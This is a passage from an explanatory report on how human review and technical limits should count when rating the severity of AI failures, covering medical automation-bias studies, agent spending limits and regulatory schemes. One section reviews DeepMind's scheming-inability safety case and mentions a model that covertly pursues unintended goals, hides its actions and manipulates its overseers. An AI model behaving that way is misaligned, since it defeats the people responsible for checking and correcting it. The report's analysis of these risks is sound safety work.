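The cancer result shows why an analyst can't use a reviewer's ordinary success rate to predict how often the reviewer will catch an AI system's mistakes. Radiologists normally find 71% of cancers and miss 29%, but in the experiment they missed 61% of those the AI system failed to flag. They also spent less time looking at these cancers, so the AI system's mistake had weakened the check that was supposed to catch it. The faulty sensor on the 737 MAX similarly weakened the pilots' ability to catch the failure.

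Real catch rates could be higher. The Dratsch experiment used simulated suggestions and deliberately built up trust before breaking it. Hospitals may also have later checks. In the heart trace study, clinicians accepted about a quarter of the wrong diagnoses, but only 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. Real catch rates could also be lower, because 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a high error rate, and reviewers who see one mistake a month may pay less attention than those who see several an hour.

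The rating also depends on the kind of mistake. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested false alarms rather than missed findings. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI help, and half of the cases included at least one false AI finding. A false alarm might lead to an unnecessary scan, while a missed aneurysm could be fatal. The two mistakes therefore need separate lines in the hazard analysis, each with its own severity and catch rate.

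### Whether review can be made better

Explanations seem to be of limited help when an AI system is wrong. In the test that RSNA reports, physicians were right only about a quarter of the time in such cases, whichever kind of explanation they saw. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which Jabbour and co-authors showed clinicians nine descriptions of hospital patients. A deliberately biased AI system lowered the clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them.

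Warnings also have a poor record. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. The review notes that nobody has run a comparable experiment on live ultrasound scanning, so figures from other kinds of imaging are only a rough guide there.

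*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial of 72 physicians trained to use AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious mistakes in three of the cases. One group also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and a coloured traffic light rating its advice on the case at hand. Physicians in that group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations.

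The true improvement could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. More importantly for a hazard rating, the score measures the quality of reasoning over all the cases, so an analyst can't convert it into a share of mistakes caught. The traffic light averaged the judgements of three other language models. If those models tend to make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, the light will be green when ChatGPT is wrong and the physician most needs a warning.

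Another approach is to hide advice that is likely to mislead. The knee MRI researchers found a middle range of AI outputs where wrong advice did more harm than right advice did good. They estimated that withholding those outputs would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. But they calculated this from existing readings, using a model fitted to those readings, so a new group of clinicians might benefit less. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) studied the same idea for predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients. They reported in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence* that this approach can improve the joint performance of people and AI.

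Withholding bad advice reduces the number of wrong outputs that reach the reviewer. An analyst should therefore lower the estimated frequency of wrong outputs, but leave the reviewer's catch rate unchanged unless there is evidence that the reviewer has also become better at spotting the remaining errors.

An organisation that wants credit for its own reviewers could measure their catch rate by planting known mistakes in their ordinary work, with a second person ready to remove any they miss. As with car drivers and plant operators, 29 catches in a row would support a rate of 90%. A miss early in the test would be a good reason to claim a lower rate.

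### Scoring a wrong outline in an FMEA

The detection score in the car industry's FMEA already covers review. A hospital could use that score to rate checks made before treatment.

In an invented example, an AI system outlines a patient's spinal cord on a scan so that planning software can keep radiation away from it. The outline leaves out part of the cord. If nobody notices, the radiation could paralyse the patient, so the severity score is 9. The occurrence score is 3. A doctor checks each outline, and the detection score is 4.

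| How the analyst scores the doctor's check | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful check, in detection only | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| A hurried check, in detection only | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| A careful check, in detection and severity | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |

The risk priority number has all the weaknesses described earlier, but the first two rows at least show that the risk grows when the doctor hurries. The third row counts the doctor's check twice, and its low severity rating would hide the possibility of paralysis from anyone deciding how long that check should take.

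A catch rate can also fall after the analysis is finished. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists on outlining structures in scans, suggests tracking how closely the AI system's outline matches the final one and how long the radiologist spends adjusting it. If the match improves and the adjustment time falls, but the AI system hasn't changed, the radiologist may be accepting outlines too readily. Easier cases could produce the same pattern, so it is a reason to test the reviewers again rather than proof that they are missing more errors.

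### Reviewers and limits

A reviewer makes harm less frequent, while a limit on what an AI system can do may reduce the worst possible harm. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, pays a company's suppliers from an account holding $3 million. The worst mistake would send all of it to a fraudster, a loss rated Critical in the US military categories.

| Measure | Effect on the worst loss |
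|---|---|
| A manager approves each payment | None, because the manager may miss the mistake |
| The agent can use only a separate account that never holds more than $80,000 | Falls to $80,000, if nobody refills the account after a bad payment |
| The bank allows the agent to pay out $50,000 a day | Limits each day's loss, but the total grows until someone notices |
| Each payment waits two days before it leaves | None if nobody looks during the two days |
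| The bank can reverse a payment within 30 days | Falls only if someone asks in time and the money is still there |

The separate account can justify lowering the severity to Negligible, since $80,000 is below the $100,000 boundary. It passes the earlier test because the agent can no longer reach the larger sum. The daily limit justifies a lower severity only if something also limits the number of days.

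A payment delay or a reversible payment falls between a reviewer and a limit. Both give people more time to avoid the harm, but someone usually has to notice the mistake. If the manager checks the account once a week, and mistakes are equally likely on any day, a two-day delay gives the manager a chance to stop only about two in seven bad payments. A forced pause between actions is more like a limit, because it restricts how many mistakes the agent can make before the next check.

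The analyst should also ask who enforces the limit. A cap written into the agent's instructions works only if the agent follows them, whereas the bank can refuse a payment whatever the agent does. Even technical barriers may fail, as later cases of AI agents will show, so the analyst should note the conditions that a lower severity rating depends on.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, proposed an early scheme that keeps the two apart. It has four indicators of whether people can step in:

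- time delay, or how long an output takes to have a significant effect, to the nearest order of magnitude
- observability, or how well people can see the system's internal state, from 0 to 5
- human attention, or how much time an operator spends watching the system, or how long passes between checks
- correctability, or how easily an operator can deal with a failure, from 0 to 5.

Under the scheme, the analyst estimates the greatest possible damage separately, by imagining that a hostile person has taken over the AI system. For the payment agent, that person would empty whichever account the agent can reach. This is a practical way to find the unmitigated severity, because it stops the analyst from assuming that the system will fail in a convenient way.

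It doesn't settle which other protections to count. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of an AI component that controls cooling in a nuclear plant. One analyst expects a lost day of production because a backup will take over. Another assumes the backup fails too and expects the loss of the reactor core. A third assumes the containment building also fails and expects harm to millions of people. The indicators also don't estimate how often a person will catch a failure, so they work better as a checklist than as a score.

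### When a late catch still does harm

It is harder to distinguish a reviewer from a limit when losses build up over time. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah assume that if switches had halted trading within five minutes and a person had to approve unusual orders, only 15% of failures would have led to harm. They estimate an expected loss of about $74 million with these controls.

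Their calculation puts the whole benefit in the chance of harm. But a halt after five minutes shortens the loss and doesn't prevent it. If the losses had built up steadily, the first five minutes would have cost about $49 million. Suppose that the halt works 85% of the time and trading otherwise runs for the full 45 minutes:

0.85 × $49 million + 0.15 × $440 million = about $108 million per failure

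Nearly $42 million of this comes from failures that the switch stopped. An analyst who treats a late catch as harmless would leave that amount out. The switch still shouldn't lower the severity of the worst outcome, since the firm can lose $440 million if the switch fails. A separate system that prevented the software from building up large positions could lower that severity.

The same thing can happen to the lender. One wrong approval costs $50,000, which is Negligible on the US military scale. If a defect led to 40 wrong approvals before a reviewer noticed, the loss would be $2 million, which is Critical. Srivastava and Sah make this point about AI agents, whose failures can accumulate over several actions and make harm both more likely and larger. The analyst can use separate lines for a mistake caught at once, one caught after a long run and one nobody catches.

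### When severity decides who reviews

Some organisations use severity to decide which AI failures a person should review. If an analyst lowers a failure's severity because a person will review it, the failure may no longer be rated severe enough to get that review.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts the four US military severity categories to rate AI failures. Monitoring software flags possible failures in an AI system and sorts them by severity.

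| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, Catastrophic | The whole process is unreliable | Stop automated processing and call in a person at once |
| L2, Critical | Materially wrong results or missed significant findings | A person reviews before anyone relies on the result |
| L3, Marginal | Results are worse but usable | People check a sample |
| L4, Negligible | Minimal effect | Software handles it or someone deals with it later |

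Suppose an AI system that helps with audits leaves a large unpaid bill out of a company's accounts. The accounts would be materially wrong, so the failure is rated L2, and an auditor must review the output before it is used. An analyst then lowers the rating to L3, reasoning that the auditor will correct the accounts. But L3 doesn't require that review, so the missing bill can reach the published accounts, and the failure is L2 again. The rating is consistent with the response it triggers only if it ignores the auditor.

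Sampling doesn't justify the lower rating. If auditors check 5% of L3 failures and recognise 90% of those, they catch 4.5% of all L3 failures.

Boston and colleagues avoid this mistake in their definitions, which describe the effect of the failure and then prescribe the review. Their full method also considers probability and exposure, but they couldn't estimate either in their experiment. Severity alone decided the response there, so nothing would have corrected a wrong severity rating. They ran an early-stage audit system 220 times on invented company documents, and the monitors produced 10,453 findings. Under the rules, the 243 findings rated L2 went to people, and the other 10,210, all rated L3, were tracked automatically.

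That saves people a lot of time, though 220 of the 243 findings came from a quirk of the test software. The experiment also included 100 sets of documents with one planted mistake each, and the monitors behaved the same way whether or not a mistake was present. Reviewers who saw only the flagged items would therefore have had no useful signal about the planted mistakes. The system had known defects that masked everything else, so a better system might do well. Until one does, an analyst shouldn't credit the reviewers with catching mistakes that the monitors can't distinguish from normal results.

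The loop can also develop slowly. A company may see that few mistakes reach its customers, conclude that its AI system is low-risk and cut the number of reviewers. To avoid this, it can base the amount of review on how severe a mistake would be if no one reviewed the output.

### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Safety work on the most advanced AI systems has also used the car industry's three factors. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines that argument.

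DeepMind hadn't said how critical the system was, so the reviewers made their own assessment from severity, exposure and controllability. They rated severity at the highest level because the possible outcomes included attacks on national infrastructure and help with biological weapons. Exposure depended on what DeepMind meant by "internal deployment". The term could include Google products with billions of users, but the reviewers considered exposure substantial even if only DeepMind's staff used the model. They thought controllability was uncertain because DeepMind hadn't described the human oversight in enough detail, and the people checking the model could suffer from automation bias, receive too many alerts or be manipulated by the model.

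They concluded that the system was probably highly critical and that its safety case was less rigorous than cars or aircraft of similar criticality would require. They added that the whole field had this shortfall. They didn't assign numbered classes, but the car industry's table shows how much the oversight claim matters. At the highest severity and exposure, the integrity level is D if controllability is poor, but B if people can reliably stop the harm.

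The reviewers accounted for their doubts about human oversight in the controllability rating, not in severity, as the procedure at the start of this section recommends. They separated exposure from severity less clearly than the car standard does, because their exposure rating also reflected the number of people a failure could reach, which had already influenced their severity rating.

The reviewers inferred limited controllability partly from the premise that a scheming model would hide what it was doing. That seems right, and it makes trials with ordinary AI mistakes weak evidence about this kind of failure, since a misread scan involves no attempt at concealment. DeepMind's tests found the model too unskilled to hide much, but that was the conclusion of the safety case. If the reviewers had used it to improve the controllability score, they would have asked for less evidence because they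 had already accepted what the evidence was meant to prove.

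## How AI laws and standards count oversight when they classify a system

A company that lowers a failure's severity rating because someone will review it may later drop the review. Regulators face a similar problem when they sort AI systems into classes, because the class usually determines which duties apply, and human oversight is often one of them. If promising oversight could lower a system's class, a company could make that promise and then no longer be required to provide the oversight.

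Most of these classes reflect what the system does and who uses it as well as the possible harm, so they aren't pure severity ratings. The scheme's designers still have to choose whether oversight counts before classification, after it, or both.

### Listed uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act puts extra duties on *high-risk* systems. One way a system can qualify as high-risk is by having a use listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, and names particular uses in each, such as selecting job applicants or scoring a person's creditworthiness.

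The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how providers, the companies that supply AI systems, should apply the list. Whether a system falls under the list depends only on whether its *intended purpose* includes a listed use. The Commission concludes that human involvement has "no effect" on this classification because it can't change the system's intended purpose.

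The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider can't avoid the high-risk class just by adding a line to its terms of service. If it presents a system as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable.

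In the earlier lending example, adding human reviewers cut the expected loss by more than 80%. With or without those reviewers, the lender's AI system is on the list if it scores individual people, but not if it scores only companies.

Once a system is classified as high-risk, human oversight is mandatory. As Bauer summarises Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the *deployer* (the organisation using the system) must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

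These duties resemble the conditions for crediting a plant operator's response, but the Act doesn't set a minimum share of failures that reviewers must catch. Bauer points out that a regulator can check whether a company has appointed and trained someone, but can't easily check whether that person is able to overturn a bad output. A lender whose reviewers miss half the failures could have the same appointment and training records as one whose reviewers miss very few.

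A practical reason to leave reviewers out of the classification is that the provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, when it may not know who will review the output or how many cases they will handle each day. The deployer chooses the reviewers later, so the provider would have to guess what share of errors another organisation's staff will catch.

The drawback is that a system that decides alone and one that advises a careful expert can fall into the same class. Bell had a similar complaint about severity ratings that never change. The benefit of oversight can still count under Article 9 of the Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to judge whether the risk remaining after its protective measures is acceptable. This is roughly the "after controls" column of a hazard record.

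Human override can also matter earlier, when the Commission decides whether to add a use to the list. Article 7 requires it to consider how autonomously such systems act and whether a person could override them. The Commission assesses a whole kind of use, so a provider can't get its own product off the list by promising good reviewers.

### The exemption for systems that don't influence decisions

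Article 6(3) lets some systems with a listed use escape the high-risk class. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 53*, an explanatory passage from the Act, gives the reason: some systems don't materially influence decisions, or don't substantially harm the interests the Act protects. A provider can claim the exemption if it intends the system for any one of these jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level
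- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as flagging contradictions in it
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless there is proper human review
- preparing for an assessment, such as finding the relevant law.

The exemption never covers *profiling*, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how reliable they are. The provider makes the assessment itself. It must also document the assessment before selling the system and register the system, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note for businesses.

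The table applies the conditions to a benefits office, assuming none of the systems profiles anyone. The first and third rows follow the Commission's examples.

| What the AI system does | Can the provider claim the exemption? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an official the relevant law and internal guidelines | Probably | The information is general and doesn't evaluate the case |
| Recommends refusing a particular application | No | A recommendation on the case plays a decisive part, even if an official signs the refusal |
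| Compares finished decisions with past ones and reports differences, which an official then examines | Yes, if the examination is thorough | The official decides whether the difference matters |
| Compares finished decisions with past ones and automatically reverses the unusual ones | No | The system replaces the official's assessment without review |

The second row matters most to anyone hoping that a human reviewer will count in a system's classification. Even if an official reads every recommendation and rejects many of them, the system still evaluates the case. The European Commission allows a provider to describe the human's role only as evidence that the system's own task is minor, so adding a requirement for human involvement isn't enough.

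Bauer describes the draft a little differently, as denying the exemption when the person can't in fact overturn the output. Under the Commission's stricter position, a system isn't exempt just because an official with full power to overturn its recommendations is present.

Human review counts directly only in the condition on decision patterns. There, an official completes an assessment, the AI system compares it with earlier ones, and a person then decides whether to change anything. The Commission wants this review to be "meaningful and comprehensive". The reviewer should consider the evidence behind the original decision as well as the system's result, and the system should explain the discrepancy instead of only flagging it.

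Here the AI system is checking a person's work, so if it misses a bad decision, the applicant is usually no worse off than without the system. A false flag is more dangerous because it may persuade an official to reverse a correct decision, much as wrong advice misled some of the clinicians reading knee scans. In the earlier formula for expected harm, this is *gH2*, the harm a protective mechanism does when nothing has failed. A thorough review should limit that harm, but an official with hundreds of flags to clear may just accept them.

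Providers also can't avoid a high-risk classification by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. Suppose one module extracts text from job applications, another ranks the applicants and a third drafts rejection letters. The first module might qualify as a narrow procedural task if sold separately. But if the modules work together to select applicants, the Commission treats them as a single high-risk system. It applies the same approach to AI agents that coordinate their actions.

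The narrow exemption seems right, given what is known about reviewers. A provider can show fairly easily that its software only sorts files, but would struggle to show that thousands of officials will examine every recommendation properly. One weakness is that the Commission's conditions replace any separate assessment of the risk. A system might be exempt even if a sorting error could send an urgent application to the wrong office and do real harm.

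### AI in products, and safeguards that can prevent a ban

AI systems can also be high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. The European Commission sets two conditions for this: the AI system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment.

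A component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The software meets the definition even if the provider intends only to save energy, because a failure could lead to carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion.

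This is closer to a severity rating than the Annex III list is, because the assessor starts with a failure and asks what harm it could cause. If the appliance also has a safety valve, the assessor has to decide whether a software failure still endangers anyone, given that the valve could stick. This is the same issue as in the earlier argument over credible outcomes.

Safeguards play a much bigger part in two bans that have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), written by an Irish law firm, the ability to produce such material isn't enough to make a system illegal. The provider breaks the law in either of two cases:

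- it intends the system for that use
- people could foreseeably and repeatedly get such output without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it.

Two image generators with the same underlying ability could therefore get opposite results because one has better filters. The rule for listed uses is the reverse, which makes sense because providers of high-risk systems can demonstrate their controls after classification, while providers of banned systems have no later stage to do so. If safeguards didn't count at once, the law would ban every general image tool capable of producing the material.

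A provider's measures count only if they are adequate, which the Act's explanatory passages describe as demonstrably preventing the output or making it sufficiently unlikely. Adequate measures include removing harmful training data, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. William Fry thinks a provider that relied only on contract terms would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

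### Current dates and guidance

The EU changed the timetable in 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It was signed on 8 July (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) and took effect on 27 July. The duties for listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The high-risk duties mostly don't apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date unless the provider significantly changes their design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A credit-scoring system sold in November 2027 could therefore operate for years without being subject to the Act's oversight duties, even if its reviewers were poor.

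The European Commission missed the deadline of 2 February 2026 that *Article 6* of the EU's AI Act set for its guidelines on classification. It published a draft on 19 May, and Legal 500 reported on 20 November that it still hadn't adopted the final version. The final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Providers also lack most of the technical standards meant to help them comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. For now, a company designing oversight has to work mainly from the text of Article 14.

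### Canada's 15% deduction

Canada's federal government counts oversight when it classifies a system, then requires more of it. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department that wants to automate decisions about people or businesses first completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Answers about the decision, the data and the possible effects add up to a *raw impact score*. Answers about consultation, data quality, appeals, human override and similar measures give a separate *mitigation score*.

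If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum impact score, gives the level:

- Level I: up to 25%
- Level II: 26% to 50%
- Level III: 51% to 75%
- Level IV: 76% to 100%

Suppose an AI system that a department plans to use for permit applications has a raw score of 56%, which is Level III. Strong mitigation lowers the score to 0.85 × 56% = 47.6%, which is Level II. The deduction doesn't always change the level.

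| Raw impact score | Level without the deduction | Score after the deduction | Level after the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | II | 23.8% | I |
| 40% | II | 34.0% | II |
| 56% | III | 47.6% | II |
| 70% | III | 59.5% | III |
| 80% | IV | 68.0% | III |
| 95% | IV | 80.8% | IV |

A system drops a level if its raw score is no more than the top score of the level below divided by 0.85. That cutoff is about 29% (25 / 0.85) for a Level II system, about 59% for Level III, and about 88% for Level IV.

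The deduction matters most for the systems with the greatest impact, because 15% of a large score is more than 15% of a small one. It lowers the level for about a sixth of the score range in Level II, a third in Level III and more than half in Level IV. This is odd for a safety scheme, since a mistaken reduction is likely to do the most damage at the highest levels.

At Levels III and IV, a person has to make the final decision, while at Levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement. In the permit example, a plan for human override could help the department reach the 80% mark and drop to Level II, where an official would no longer have to decide each case.

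Human override, however, earns only some of the mitigation points, so a department needs many other good answers to reach 80%. The department also has to update the assessment if it changes what the system does. Dropping the override might then bring the mitigation score back below 80% and restore Level III.

However, oversight can affect the score twice, because the raw impact questions also cover whether the system supports an official or replaces one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fully automated system would score 62%, and leaving the decision to an official lowers the score to 58%. Both scores are Level III. The 15% deduction alone would lower 62% to 52.7%, which is also Level III. The same official contributes to both reductions, which together lower the score to 0.85 × 58 = 49.3%, or Level II.

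A department could avoid relying on this result by keeping the raw score next to the final one and basing its review arrangements on the raw score.

### Two answers for medical software

Medical device makers can encounter both answers in the same product. Suppose software controls a pump that gives a patient painkillers. Pumping the drug too fast could stop the patient's breathing, but a separate mechanical limiter keeps the flow below a lethal rate.

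The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ignores the limiter when it decides how much software documentation to request. Under its 2023 guidance on premarket submissions for device software, a manufacturer provides Enhanced documentation if a software failure could present a probable risk of death or serious injury, and Basic documentation otherwise. The manufacturer assesses that risk before considering any control measures. The pump therefore needs Enhanced documentation, which includes the detailed software design and the results of lower-level tests.

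Under IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, the limiter can lower the software's safety class. The 2006 version let manufacturers lower the class by one step because of a hardware control. The 2015 amendment lets them count any suitable control outside the software system before considering the harm that could still result.

| Result after counting outside controls | Software safety class |
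|---|---|
| No unacceptable risk | A |
| Unacceptable risk of an injury that isn't serious | B |
| Unacceptable risk of death or serious injury | C |

If the limiter reliably prevents every harmful dose, the pump software could be in Class A, which requires the least development work. If it prevents lethal doses but still allows doses that make patients briefly ill, the software would probably be in Class B. A check written into the same software doesn't lower the class, since the fault that causes the overdose could also disable the check. The manufacturer also has to assume that the software will fail, so it can't claim a lower class on the grounds that its programmers rarely make mistakes.

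The two rules differ mostly because they serve different purposes. The FDA is deciding what evidence it needs. If the limiter reduced the required documentation, the agency would have less information about software that becomes dangerous when the limiter fails. IEC 62304 governs how much work goes into the software, and there is less reason to require the strictest process for software that can't cause serious harm on its own. ECSS similarly distinguishes the severity of a function from the category of the software that performs it.

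ECSS, though, lets protection lower the software's category by only one step, while IEC 62304 allows a drop from Class C to Class A. An outside control may also be a healthcare procedure, such as a nurse checking the dose. A manufacturer who puts software in Class A because of that check is claiming that the nurse will catch errors very reliably. Clinicians often miss AI mistakes in experiments, so a mechanical limiter is a much safer basis for the lower class.

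The FDA guidance replaced a 2005 version and isn't legally binding. Standards committees have been preparing a second edition of IEC 62304, so a manufacturer should check which edition applies before relying on the 2015 rule. For now, the same pump software can be Class A under the standard and still need Enhanced documentation for the FDA.

### Machine learning in aircraft and spacecraft

EASA builds the human's role into the grade itself. In its guidance on *machine learning*, meaning software that engineers train on data instead of programming every rule, it sorts applications into three levels:

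- Level 1 is assistance to a human.
- Level 2 is *human-AI teaming*, in which people and the AI system share operational authority.
- Level 3 is advanced automation.

The second issue of the guidance covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA plans to address Level 3 in a later document. The worked examples include suggesting radio frequencies to a pilot, estimating how fast aircraft will climb, and taxiing an aircraft automatically. EASA calls its objectives a first usable set, not definitive guidance, but it may refer to them in individual certification projects.

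A grade based on the human's role is useful for choosing requirements because it describes what the AI system does. A pilot who only receives suggestions needs to understand them, while a pilot who shares control with an AI system also needs to know at all times who is doing what. EASA therefore has objectives for explanations, teaming and managing errors. An AI system gets a lower level because a human is present, but it also has to meet requirements that should make the human's job possible.

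EASA handles an application's *criticality* separately, through a safety assessment, and an analyst could count the pilot a second time there. Suppose an AI system suggests the wrong radio frequency. The analyst could put the system in Level 1 because the pilot decides whether to use the suggestion, then rate the failure as Minor because the pilot will notice the mistake. The Minor rating needs evidence of how often pilots notice such mistakes, which the Level 1 grade doesn't provide because it only describes the pilot's job.

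ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) covers machine learning software in European space projects, except in Category A, the most critical category. ECSS explains that its ordinary software requirements suit programs that always respond the same way to the same input, and aren't adapted to systems that learn. Space agencies have no finished qualification standard for AI, so each project sets its own.

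The exclusion depends partly on what surrounds the software. As with the cabin heater, protection can move software from Category A to Category B, but any software that provides the protection must then be in Category A.

Suppose a trained model chooses where a crewed lander touches down. If nothing can stop a fatal choice, the model is in Category A and outside the handbook's scope. Now suppose engineers add a conventional program that rejects sites that are too steep. If they can show that this program catches the dangerous choices in time, the model moves to Category B, and the Category A requirements apply to the conventional program.

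ECSS recommends this kind of design, which it calls a *safety cage*. Engineers identify the warning states and catastrophic states the system could reach, and separate processes run in parallel with the model to keep the system away from the catastrophic ones. The safety bag described earlier does a similar job.

A safety cage protects only against dangers its designers thought of. A slope check won't reject a flat site covered in loose dust if nobody listed dust as a danger. But engineers can examine and test a simple slope rule much more easily than a trained model, which is a good reason to give the rule the more critical job.

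A ground controller following a procedure could also, in principle, move the model to Category B. That would rarely work for a lander, because the controller has to act before the harm occurs, and the signal delay alone may use up the available time. In effect, a project that follows the handbook can't make a trained model the only thing preventing a death.

### Capability thresholds for frontier models

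Developers of the most capable AI models classify each model by what it could do without safeguards, then decide whether to release it by judging the risk that remains with safeguards in place. In the earlier notation, the class depends on something like *H0*, the harm if the protection fails, and the release decision also depends on *q*, the chance that it fails.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create new ones. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development, since it could do harm before any customer uses it.

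In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, two days before it began releasing the model. Astra is still classified as Critical even though the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. If OpenAI had lowered the classification because of those refusals, they would have become a reason to require weaker safeguards, including weaker refusals.

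Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also assesses the models' abilities with safeguards off. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could then significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A model can therefore be dangerous enough to need safeguards without reaching a particular threshold.

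There are good reasons to leave the safeguards out of the class. Users may get around a refusal, thieves may copy the model and remove its filters, and the developer's own staff may work with a version that has none. Leaving the safeguards out also keeps the class the same when the developer changes a filter, so people inside and outside the company can compare models.

These schemes have two weaknesses. First, testers can underestimate a model's ability if they don't find the best way to use it, which makes its class too low even before anyone considers safeguards. Second, the developer usually judges both the model's ability and the remaining risk, and it has a commercial interest in release. A capability threshold that a company sets for itself doesn't provide an outside check like the FDA's power to question a pump manufacturer's claims before the pump goes on sale.

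### When each scheme counts oversight

In the table, "before" means that oversight or another control can change a system's class, and "after" means that the control matters once the system has a class.

| Scheme | When oversight or another control counts | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed uses | After | Oversight is a duty for high-risk systems and can't remove them from the class |
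| EU AI Act, exemption for detecting decision patterns | Before | Proper human review can help keep a system out of the high-risk class |
| EU AI Act, bans on generating sexual images | Before | Adequate technical safeguards can keep a general tool outside the ban |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Both | The human's role affects the raw score and the mitigation score, and the final level determines whether a person must decide |
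| FDA guidance on device software | After | The manufacturer assesses the risk without controls, then documents them |
| IEC 62304 with its 2015 amendment | Before | Controls outside the software can lower its safety class |
| EASA guidance on machine learning | Both | The human's role sets the level, and further objectives support that role |
| ECSS rules and machine learning handbook | Both | Protection can't lower a function's severity, but can lower the category of its software, and must then be shown to work |
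| OpenAI and Anthropic | After | Thresholds depend on ability without safeguards, and release depends on the risk that remains with them |

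## Rating incidents that a person or a safeguard stopped

Analysts make the ratings described so far before anything goes wrong, so they have to estimate whether a control will work. After an event, they know whether it did. If a pharmacist catches an AI system's tenfold overdose before it reaches the patient, the hospital still has to rate the incident. It can rate the *actual severity*, which is the harm done (here, none), or the *potential severity*, which is the harm the event could have done (here, a death).

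Aviation investigators treat accidents and serious incidents as closely related. ICAO (2022) quotes a note from the international rules on accident investigation, according to which the difference between the two "lies only in the result".

A control that prevented harm in one incident may also fail in the next, and one success is weak evidence of its reliability. Suppose the hospital doesn't know whether its pharmacist catches 90% of such mistakes or only 50%, and considers both equally likely. After one catch, the chance that the true figure is 90% rises only from 50% to 64%.

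### The Ministry of Defence scale

People who report an air safety occurrence to the UK Ministry of Defence choose a level of "perceived severity" based on the *barriers*, or controls, that remained between the event and serious harm.

| Level | What remained to prevent death or significant injury |
|---|---|
| High | Few or no credible barriers, so chance decided the outcome |
| Medium | Barriers that were weak or that people could miss |
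| Low | Barriers that seem adequate |
| Negligible | Nothing was needed, because the event had no readily conceivable way to kill or seriously injure anyone |

Reporters rate the risk that they faced, or that someone else in their position might face, without making any allowance for luck. If the same thing could commonly happen in a worse setting, such as another phase of flight, they rate it for that setting and explain this in the report. They always rate an event High if it killed someone or caused an injury that British law requires employers to report.

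High, Medium and Low all concern the same harm and differ only in the chance of avoiding it. The scale therefore mostly measures *q*, the probability that the protection fails, even though the Ministry of Defence calls it a severity scale. Under the earlier test, these barriers would be counted in the likelihood.

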